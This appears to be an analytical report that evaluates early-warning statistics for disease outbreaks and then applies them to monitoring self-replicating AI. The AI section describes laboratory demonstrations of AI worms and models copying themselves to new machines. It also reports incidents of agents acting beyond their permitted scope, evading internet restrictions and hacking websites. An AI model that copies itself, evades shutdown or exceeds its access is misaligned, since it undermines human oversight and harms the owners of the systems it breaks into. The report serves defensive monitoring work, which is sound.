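Applying the same method to many outbreaks would avoid some of these problems. A 2025 preprint, *Early warning signals of emerging infectious diseases*, tested 19 indicators on 184 time series from 134 regions, covering 390 outbreaks of 31 diseases. It combined the indicators with time-to-event analysis, a method from medical statistics for estimating how likely an event is at each moment, given that it has not happened yet. It concluded that the indicators reliably warn of outbreaks, and that combining the most accurate ones gives an average of 18 to 21 days' warning.

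This is a far larger collection of outbreaks than any other study has tested, but the preprint's abstract does not define an outbreak, describe a comparison group or give a false alarm rate. Without a false alarm rate, the lead time means little. If an alarm goes off at random, once every 20 days on average, the most recent alarm before any outbreak will have come an average of 20 days earlier. A worthless alarm could therefore match the preprint's lead time if it went off at the right average rate. Choosing the most accurate of 19 indicators also makes the combination look better than it is, unless it is tested on different outbreaks from those used to choose it.

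In the preprint, lead times were longer for pathogens with longer incubation times and in regions with higher income and life expectancy, as measured by the human development index. Longer incubation may leave more time for a warning because outbreaks develop more slowly, and the regional difference could reflect better reporting in richer regions. According to the preprint, earlier monitoring and better surveillance might lengthen the lead time.

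### Correlations between places

Some methods track changes in how case counts in different places fluctuate together, instead of analysing one series at a time. Near a transition, counts in a group of connected places, called a dynamical network marker, should fluctuate more widely and become more closely correlated. Delecroix and colleagues found five studies that used these markers, with sensitivities from 0.74 to 1 and lead times from three days to two months.

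Two of the five studies covered yearly influenza outbreaks in Japan. They used population and transport data to link areas into a network, then tracked how closely case counts in connected areas moved together. The review gives their performance as 0.898 and their lead time as three to nine weeks.

But influenza comes back every winter, so the markers should be compared with a forecast based only on the date. Delecroix and colleagues also argue that seasonal changes in R are probably too fast for critical slowing down to be detectable. If they are right, the markers in Japan probably detected something else, such as early growth in several areas at once.

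Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the COVID-19 transmission in Italy based on the minimum spanning tree*, applied a similar method to daily cases in Italy's regions from February to November 2020. They connected neighbouring regions and gave each connection a daily weight:

weight = (change in the two regions' average standard deviation) × (change in the correlation between them)

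Both changes are absolute differences from the previous day. If the average standard deviation goes from 100 to 110 and the correlation from 0.80 to 0.83, the weight is 10 × 0.03, or 0.3. The method then finds the set of connections that links all the regions with the smallest total weight, which limits the influence of one abnormal pair. It raises an alarm when this total doubles.

For the first wave, the warning signal appeared on 6 March, about 15 days before daily cases peaked. Dong and colleagues defined the peak as the outbreak point, so this lead time cannot be compared with that of a warning given before R rises above 1. They dated the start of the wave to mid-February, which means R was already above 1 when the signal appeared. It fell back to 1 only around the peak.

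For the second wave, Dong and colleagues reported an alarm about ten days before cases "skyrocketed". They date the acceleration in cases to early October, but their maps still show the normal stage on 12 October and first show the warning stage on 20 October. The standard machine-learning classifier they used for comparison gave its alarm on 28 September, which they dismissed as too early to be useful. That alarm would have been the better of the two for a health agency hoping to act before cases accelerated.

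The indicator can also respond to growth alone. The standard deviation is calculated from all the counts so far, so it rises quickly when cases climb far above their earlier level. Because the formula ignores signs, a falling correlation raises the indicator as much as a rising one, although the theory predicts only a rise. Dong and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.93, against 0.91 for the classifier, but no false alarm rate. With two waves in one country, that difference is too small to favour either method.

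### An experiment with true controls

Surveillance records rarely include a matching population in which R stayed low, but researchers can create one in a laboratory. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment on eight populations of water fleas exposed to a gut parasite. Four stayed at 10°C, too cold for the parasite to sustain itself. The other four warmed by half a degree every 15 days. A model of the parasite predicted that R would pass 1 in these populations on day 60, when they reached 12°C.

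The set-up resembles the import model. Every third day, the experimenters removed 12 fleas from each population, checked them for infection and replaced them with three from infected stock and nine from uninfected stock. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues looked for trends in ten indicators up to day 60. They counted a trend as a signal if, in each of four tests, it was stronger than about 95% of the trends expected by chance.

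Variance gave a signal in two of the four warmed populations and one of the four controls. The mean gave a signal in one warmed population and one control. The samples contained too many zeros to calculate autocorrelation.

Eight populations are too few to show that variance is useless. If warming made no difference and three of the eight gave a signal, at least two of them would be warmed populations half the time. The 2,000 simulations of the same experiment, half of them with warming, are more informative. Even with a complete count of infected fleas, variance had an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.63 and autocorrelation 0.50 to 0.52. The mean did better, at 0.65 to 0.69. When the simulations included the sampling of 12 fleas every third day, the AUC of variance dropped to 0.46.

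The experiment probably approached the threshold too quickly to test the theory fairly. At the rate the experimenters replaced the water, a parasite spore lasted an average of 35 days, so the 60 days before the threshold were less than two spore lifetimes, and the infection had little time to adjust to each new temperature. But health agencies also face fast approaches to a threshold and small samples, and the false signal in the control population came from scattered zeros and ones, a kind of data they often have.

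### When outbreaks are rare

A false alarm rate matters more when few places are heading for an outbreak. Brett and Rohani's pertussis classifier gave alarms in nearly all of the 37 resurgent states and in 30% to 50% of the 12 others. If it had flagged all 37 and 40% of the others, about five warnings would have been false and about 89% would have been correct.

Now suppose that only one place in twenty is heading for an outbreak. Among 100 places, the same classifier would flag all five that are, plus 38 of the 95 that are not. Only 12% of its warnings would be right, although the classifier itself has not changed. In general, if a share p of places is heading for an outbreak, and the classifier has sensitivity s and false alarm rate f, then

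share of warnings that are right = ps/(ps + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this formula to a method that never misses an outbreak.

| Places heading for an outbreak | 40% false alarm rate | 10% false alarm rate | 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 in 49 | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| 1 in 5 | 38% | 71% | 83% |
| 1 in 20 | 12% | 34% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 9% | 17% |

The share of places heading for an outbreak also depends on the length of time the warning covers. If a city has one outbreak every ten years and a warning covers the next three weeks, the chance of an outbreak starting in that period is about 0.6%. With perfect sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, about one warning in ten would be right.

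Such a method could still help an agency rule out places. In the example with 100 places and a 40% false alarm rate, it would correctly clear 57, leaving 43 for closer investigation. That is worthwhile if the next step is cheap, such as testing more samples, but not if it is a mass vaccination campaign. The example also generously assumes that the method misses nothing.

### Ordinary alarms based on case counts

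Health agencies already use simpler alarms that sound when there are more cases than usual. Thayer, Marzan-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Dengue epidemic alert thresholds for surveillance and decision-making in Puerto Rico*, developed one from 86,282 confirmed or probable dengue cases reported since 1986. They fitted a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts that vary widely, to the weekly numbers. The study's preprint, *Dengue epidemic alert thresholds, a tool for surveillance and epidemic detection*, compares possible alarm levels at the 60th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

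When Thayer and colleagues fitted the model as if each year's data were arriving in real time, the 75th percentile agreed best with Puerto Rico's past dengue epidemics. Weekly counts should exceed this level about a quarter of the time. Because high weeks tend to cluster, that corresponds to roughly one epidemic every four years, according to *Dengue Outbreak and Response*, an account of the island's 2024 epidemic. Epidemics there are therefore common enough for a moderately accurate alarm to be right fairly often.

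The threshold was also tested in real time in March 2024, when Puerto Rico's health department declared a public health emergency after an out-of-season surge took cases above it. Cases stayed above the threshold for the rest of the year and through January 2025. The island reported 6,291 cases in 2024, and weekly cases peaked in week 40, around the start of October.

This alarm sounds only when cases are already high, so it isn't designed to detect an approach to R = 1. But if Thayer and colleagues had measured its lead time to the peak, as Dong and colleagues did in Italy, they could have reported a lead of about six months. Brett and Rohani's classifier gave warnings 4 to 18 months before four dengue outbreaks on the same island, but four of its eight alarms gave no advance warning of a large outbreak. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same years, which would be a simple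 way to test whether the classifier's earlier warnings are worth its false alarms.

Other ordinary alarms give earlier warning by using data that arrive sooner. Santos Silva and colleagues (2025) used a standard algorithm to detect unusual numbers of visits to primary care clinics in Brazil. It flagged 48.5% of dengue outbreaks up to four weeks before existing surveillance detected them at a threshold of 100 cases per 100,000 people, and 68.4% at a threshold of 300. *Forecasting and Early Warning Systems for Dengue Outbreaks*, a 2026 review, gives a typical lead of one to two weeks for that algorithm and one to six weeks for a World Health Organization system that also uses weather data. The 18 to 21 days in the preprint on 31 diseases fall within the range for the World Health Organization system.

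*A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* describes a US system that combines Google searches with health data. During live operation in all 50 states from August 2024, it detected 98% of outbreak onsets and 97% of peaks. Respiratory outbreaks are expected in every state each winter, so the difficulty is predicting when they will occur. Live operation is still a harder test than any in the retrospective studies of slowing down, because nobody could adjust the method after seeing the outcome.

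### The studies side by side

The table lists the tests of warnings before outbreaks and peaks, followed by three ordinary alarms. A dash means that no figure is available or the measure does not apply.

| Study | Disease and place | Design | Hits | False alarms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | Malaria, Kericho | One record, ten indicators | One outbreak; five indicators gave signals | Not measured | 4 to 24 months before the spike in cases, for the lasting signals |
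| Pananos and colleagues | Opinion on measles vaccination, US | Tweets around one outbreak | 11 of 18 trends rose | Simulated control only | — |
| Brett and Rohani | Mumps, England | Classifier trained on simulations | National outbreak | 4.6 of 157 authorities in alarm in an average week before 2000 | 4 years before the visible outbreak |
| Brett and Rohani | Pertussis, US | Same classifier | Nearly all of 37 states | 30% to 50% of 12 states | — |
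| Brett and Rohani | Dengue, Puerto Rico | Same classifier | Four large outbreaks | Four of eight alarms gave no advance warning of a large outbreak | 4 to 18 months before the outbreak |
| Brett and Rohani | Plague, Madagascar | Same classifier | One outbreak | Not measured | 30 days before take-off |
| Kuehn and colleagues | Measles, 60 British cities | Growth rate over short runs of reports | Better than chance | Common with very short runs | Up to 2.5 months, by the scoring rule |
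| Kaur and colleagues | COVID-19 first wave, nine countries | Cumulative cases, shuffled series | Variance significant in four countries, autocorrelation in two | Not reported | Not reported |
| O'Brien and Clements | COVID-19, UK and other countries | Combined score | 72% of waves, including late warnings | Not reported | 13 days before take-off, average for second waves |
| Dablander and colleagues | COVID-19, 27 European countries | Ten indicators, generated null series | 22 of 270 trends rose, 61 fell | Not measured on real data | — |
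| Proverbio and colleagues | COVID-19, ten places | Variance compared with earlier trends | AUC 0.67–0.71 in six places, 0.09–0.20 in four | — | Up to 5 days before R was almost certainly above 1 |
| Looker and colleagues | COVID-19, England | Variance in local areas and across regions | 271 of 315 areas | Not measured | 4 to 23 days before the peak, across regions |
| Bernal-Alvarado and Delepine | COVID-19, Germany | Correlation over distance | 350 of 400 districts | — | Median of 3 days before the rise in cases |
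| Chakraborty and colleagues | COVID-19, Edmonton | Neural network | Seven of seven crossings of R = 1 | About half of the shortened series | — |
| Miry and colleagues | Influenza, UK | Neural network | AUC 0.73 | — | — |
| Gao and colleagues | COVID-19 and SARS, four data sets | 32 classifiers | Two did well on all four | Most that recognised COVID-19 outbreaks also flagged SARS | — |
| Two studies in the review by Delecroix and colleagues | Influenza, Japan | Correlations between areas | Performance of 0.898 | Not reported | 3 to 9 weeks before the yearly outbreak |
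| Dong and colleagues | COVID-19, Italy | Correlations between regions | Two of two waves | Not reported | 15 days before the first peak |
| *Early warning signals of emerging infectious diseases* | 31 diseases, 134 regions | 19 indicators, 184 series | 390 outbreaks tested | — | 18 to 21 days before the outbreak, on average |
| Jarvis-Cross and colleagues | Parasite of water fleas | Experiment, variance | Two of four warmed populations | One of four controls | — |
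| Tredennick and colleagues | Measles, Niger | Simulations fitted to case reports | AUC often near 1 before re-emergence | — | — |
| Arnold and Ferrari | Measles with look-alike illnesses | Simulations | AUC up to 0.70, near 0.5 when look-alikes came in epidemics | — | — |
| Delecroix and colleagues | West Nile virus | Simulations, several species | AUC 0.56–0.94 | — | — |
| Thayer and colleagues | Dengue, Puerto Rico | Ordinary threshold, used live | 2024 epidemic | — | None intended |
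| Santos Silva and colleagues | Dengue, Brazil | Ordinary alarm on clinic visits | 48.5% or 68.4% of outbreaks | — | Up to 4 weeks before existing surveillance |
| *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* | Respiratory diseases, US | Searches and health data, used live | 98% of onsets | — | — |

The lead times of many months or years all come from malaria, mumps and dengue, where the conditions for an outbreak built up slowly. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), a survey of the wider field, likewise attributes the indicators' uneven record mainly to how quickly contagion develops and to the type of noise in the data. But those long lead times were measured to a visible outbreak, whereas the theory predicts a warning before R passes 1. The only lead time in the table that comes close to measuring that is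 Proverbio and colleagues' five days in Luxembourg, which is doubtful.

Only three of the tests report a false alarm rate for comparison series: 25% for variance in the water fleas, 30% to 50% for pertussis, and about half in Edmonton, where R did reach 1 soon afterwards. If one place in twenty were heading for an outbreak, only about 10% to 15% of warnings would be correct at the hit and false alarm rates in these tests.

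## What the record implies for incidents of self-copying AI

An AI replicator is an AI system that can copy itself to new computers and keep running there without its developers' permission. Nobody seems to have tested variance, autocorrelation or related indicators on counts of AI replicators, computer worms or other malware. Applying the disease results to AI replicators is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how similarly copies and infections would spread.

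### What R would mean for a replicator

For a replicator, R would be the average number of new lasting copies that one copy makes before someone shuts it down. A lasting copy is one that keeps running and can copy itself in turn. In the import model, a deliberate launch or an escape from a test corresponds to an imported case, and a shutdown to a recovery. If copies survive for three days on average and each makes one lasting copy every six days, R is 0.5. Defenders can lower R by making copying harder or by finding copies sooner. If R is 0.9 when copies survive for three days on average, cutting that time to two days lowers R to 0.6.

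R depends on how long copies survive as well as how fast they are made. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models spreading across household devices might double in number every few days. If they doubled every three days with nobody removing them, each copy would make about 0.23 new ones a day. At that rate, R would exceed 1 only if copies survived more than 4.3 days on average.

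Test scores do not estimate R either. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has 86 tasks covering skills such as obtaining computing power and staying in operation. AISI notes that these tasks test component skills, not the whole process of copying. The five models in the original study posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they were improving rapidly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites later AISI figures showing that capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts at self-replication.

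R depends on how often a model tries to copy itself and whether the copies last, so a score of 60% does not mean that R is 0.6. A model that can copy itself but never tries has an R of 0, while one that succeeds in 5% of attempts has an R of 5 if each copy has time for 100 attempts and the new copies last. According to Air and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR defined rogue replication in 2024 as a threat from agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. R depends on both abilities, and evading shutdown depends as much on the defenders as on the model.

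### Copying in laboratories and hacking outside them

Several groups demonstrated the whole process in laboratories in 2026. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had given common security weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, and its longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations. These results do not give an estimate of R, because nobody was trying to shut the copies down. The ratio of new copies to all copies, about 0.95 here, is not an estimate of R either, because it is below 1 for any finite outbreak that starts from a single copy, however fast it spreads.

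In the experiment by Air and colleagues, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had one easily exploited weakness and no other defences, and the model already had its location. Air and colleagues thought the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable machines powerful enough to run a model.

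Zhou and Freeman's work for the AI company Anthropic concerns cheaper hardware, such as television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if those models kept improving at their past rate.

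Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the machines open to anyone. The trials show that a model can carry out the whole process in simplified conditions. But access to new machines is one of the main things that would limit R in practice, so the trials provide little evidence about R on the open internet.

The publicly known incidents outside laboratories mostly involve hacking rather than copying. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, August 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, all in ten of the runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, but no model escaped its test environment. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues,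 2026) reports that agents used a web security service to get around restrictions on their internet access and tried three times to hack public data providers. There seems to be no confirmed case of an AI replicator sustaining itself outside a laboratory, and so no series of counts on which to test the indicators.

### A new model could raise R in a step

In disease, the long lead times came from slow changes such as the failure of chloroquine. Software can change much faster. Air and colleagues asked successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to break into an undefended machine and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. The table gives their success rates, excluding runs in which the model refused. The last column is a hypothetical R, assuming that each copy makes five such attempts before shutdown and that every working copy lasts and is as capable as the original.

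| Model | Released | Success rate | Hypothetical R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 4.0 |

Under these assumptions, R jumps from 0.8 to 4 with a single release and skips the range just below 1, where the indicators should change most. The assumptions are generous, since the copies in the experiment ran a weaker model than the one that made them. Fewer attempts would lower every value in the column, but the last jump would still be fivefold.

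Most of that jump came from the final step, getting the copied model to respond to requests. Among runs that reached this step, the success rate rose from 23% for Opus 4.5 to 85% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 had already gained full control of the target in every run it did not refuse. When every step has to work, one weak step can keep R low while the others improve, and R can rise sharply once a new model gets better at that step.

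In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons, a measure of general AI capability, were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The approach to the Kericho malaria outbreak lasted 136 months, long enough for about 38 doublings at that rate.

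However, R depends on more than capability. Time horizons could double while R stayed flat if defenders improved just as quickly. R could also jump without any new model, for instance when someone publishes a serious software flaw. Guan and colleagues' worm exploited three vulnerabilities published after its model's training cutoff.

WannaCry, an ordinary computer worm, reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. Its R must have been well above 1 almost from the start, with no slow approach to that threshold, so critical slowing down could not have given a warning. The same was true before the first wave of COVID-19.

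A new model is also like a new variant of a virus. If small incidents involving older models have been dying out for months, the fluctuations in those incidents reflect the R of the older models, and we can infer little from them about the R of a replicator running the new one.

### Low counts, irregular launches and uneven reporting

The number of AI copies might settle at a low level more easily than COVID-19 cases did between Europe's waves. If copies last three days, the excess left by a large incident halves every 4.2 days at R = 0.5, and less than 1% remains after a month. But at R = 0.9, 37% would remain after a month, and indicators computed during that month would mainly track the clean-up.

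Infrequent introductions are a more serious problem. If someone launched a replicator once a month on average and copies lasted three days, the number of running copies would be zero 87% of the time at R = 0.5 and 77% of the time even at R = 0.9. The series would be mostly zeros, and zeros made autocorrelation unreliable in the West Nile simulations and impossible to compute in the water-flea experiment.

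Launches may also come in bursts. Of the 19 actions AISI found, 17 involved the same model, and all came from a single cyber challenge. Cable and colleagues linked at least some of the activity they found to swarms of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. If one developer starts thousands of agents in a week, the variance of incidents can rise sharply with no change in R. Imported malaria at Kericho was a much steadier source of disturbances, because tea pickers went home every year.

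More rogue deployments might start inside AI companies. Robert Wiblin, discussing a 2026 report by METR, attributes the motive for them to training, which rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. These deployments would happen where logs are best, but the company could also change its training or controls suddenly.

Reporting is far from steady. The online database *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 5 reported attacks involving AI in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Its compilers caution that these are counts of "what got noticed and written up". Some of the growth must reflect more attacks, but companies and journalists have also been looking harder for them. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers, so one organisation's decision to publish can noticeably change a month's count.

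The counts also change as earlier incidents are discovered. Cable and colleagues published their findings on 23 September 2026 but traced the activity back to at least 6 March, at least two months before the earliest incident then known. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the attacks they uncovered included undisclosed ones on a US data site and the University of New Mexico. Anthropic first announced three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) later reported a fourth. Indicators computed in April 2026 would have included none of these cases. Most retrospective disease studies avoid this problem because they use the final version of the record.

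Misidentified cases could distort the indicators as much as missing ones. In 197 of the 289 incidents in the database, AI assisted a human attacker, and it ran the attack on its own in only 25. Conventional malware and human-led attacks can be mistaken for self-copying AI, as rubella can for measles. These look-alikes come in waves and can make the indicators no better than guessing.

### How long a record would take

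Even with perfect reporting, the indicators need a long record. Telling R = 0.5 from R = 0.8 takes two windows of about 86 readings each, with one reading per average lifetime of a copy. If copies last three days on average, the two windows span about 17 months. R would have to stay almost constant within each window for the indicators to work, but AI time horizons would become about 26 times as long over those 17 months if METR's trend continued.

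The lifetime of a copy matters a great deal, as the table shows.

| Average time before shutdown | Time needed for two windows | Doublings of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 43 days | 0.4 |
| 1 day | 5.7 months | 1.6 |
| 3 days | 17 months | 4.7 |
| 10 days | 4.7 years | 15.7 |

Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. The three-day figure is a guess, chosen for illustration. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each copy on household devices would probably take a day or more to make, so copies would have to survive there for at least a day or so for R to come near 1. In data centres, where Air and colleagues' models needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy, R could approach 1 with much shorter lifetimes, and the record could be correspondingly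 shorter.

These figures assume that every copy appears in the data. If each reading includes only one copy in ten, each window needs at least 230 intervals, and at three days per copy the comparison takes almost four years. With complete data, raising the chance of a clear result from about 50% to 80% would take about 34 months.

The daily counts that Cable and colleagues reconstructed are the closest to a suitable record. They cover about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents between November 2025 and September 2026. This period contains about 109 three-day intervals, enough for one window but not two. The scans also measure how much agents used a single website, so a rise in them would not mean that agents were making more copies.

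Autocorrelation is harder to interpret for replicators than for most diseases, because the lifetime of a copy depends on how fast defenders work, whereas the infectious period of measles is much the same from year to year. Suppose that R stays at 0.8 while the lifetime of a copy falls from three days to one, because both copying and shutdown have become three times as fast. The autocorrelation between readings three days apart would drop from 0.82 to 0.55. An analyst might conclude that the replicator had become less of a threat, although R had not changed.

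### Where software could be easier to monitor than disease

Computer logs can be far more detailed than case reports. A developer can count every test run, including those in which nothing happened, whereas a hospital rarely knows how many people it failed to test. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to a statement quoted by the technology blog Pixel Envy. With complete logs, an analyst could correct for changes in the number of runs, which would remove one common cause of false trends.

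More frequent readings would help only a little. Ten readings per lifetime would shorten the comparison from 17 months to about 13.

The larger advantage is that logs might show which copy made which. Guan and colleagues could draw a complete family tree for every run of their worm. With such trees, investigators could calculate R directly instead of inferring it from fluctuations, which would make the variance and autocorrelation largely unnecessary. If 50 separate launches led to 100 copies in all, counting the original 50, then R is 1 − 50/100, or 0.5. If 50 later launches led to 250 copies, R has risen to 0.8. Under the import model, the difference between those two estimates is about 2.6 standard errors, which is better than with the indicators at 86 intervals per window. Undetected copies would break the trees into smaller pieces and make R look too low, so this method also needs good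 detection.

Failed attempts at self-copying could supply the small introductions that the theory requires. People already launch a lot of ordinary malware, and if many of them tried AI replicators that soon died out, defenders would have a steady stream of short chains of copying to study, including some with only one or two copies. The import model works best under these conditions, which could arise if small models become just capable enough to copy themselves occasionally.

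Internet providers might be able to count self-copying attempts consistently. Stanciuc notes that a spreading model would send large files between devices that do not normally communicate. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention. An automatic count of unusual transfers would not depend on what journalists chose to cover, but it would include false positives because large model transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, as Air and colleagues point out.

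R could also rise gradually. Cheap devices that never receive security updates accumulate, much as susceptible children do when vaccination falls. Stanciuc reported that a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf had already infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand television boxes. If the models stayed the same while the number of vulnerable devices grew, R would drift upwards as the theory assumes. Replicators might also improve as they spread. Nolan reported that when small models in Zhou and Freeman's study left notes for later copies, success at one setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. That is more gradual than the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But a few generations could pass in a week or two, which is far too quick for a 17-month comparison.

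### What a rise, a fall or silence would justify

A rise in variance or autocorrelation would be a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence that R was nearing 1. More launches, better detection, a wave of ordinary malware or growth that had already begun could produce the same rise. The rise would be stronger evidence if the number of launches and the share of copies detected had both stayed constant, and if autocorrelation had risen along with variance.

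If there were a 5% chance that a replicator was approaching R = 1, a single signal would raise that chance to only about 10% to 15%, as in the calculation for rare outbreaks. That could justify a low-effort response, such as tracing recent copies or checking the logs for missed ones, but hardly one as disruptive as disconnecting millions of devices. Real incident data would probably be messier than the data behind these percentages.

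A fall in the indicators should not reassure anyone unless its cause is clear. The aftermath of a large AI incident could lower the indicators while R rose, as the fading first wave of COVID-19 did in Europe. A drop in reporting or faster shutdowns could also lower them. If defenders had traced nearly all copies and found that the chains of copying were getting shorter, they could reasonably conclude that R had fallen, but their evidence would be the chains rather than the indicators.

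Indicators that stay flat would justify very little reassurance. At the hit and false alarm rates for variance in the water-flea experiment, they would lower the 5% chance only to about 3%. *Early warning signals: The charted and uncharted territories* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews many kinds of system and concludes that some abrupt changes happen without any slowing down. A jump in R caused by a new model would be such a change. Flat indicators on the day before a release would leave the chance of an outbreak after it almost unchanged, because every incident in the data would have involved an older model.
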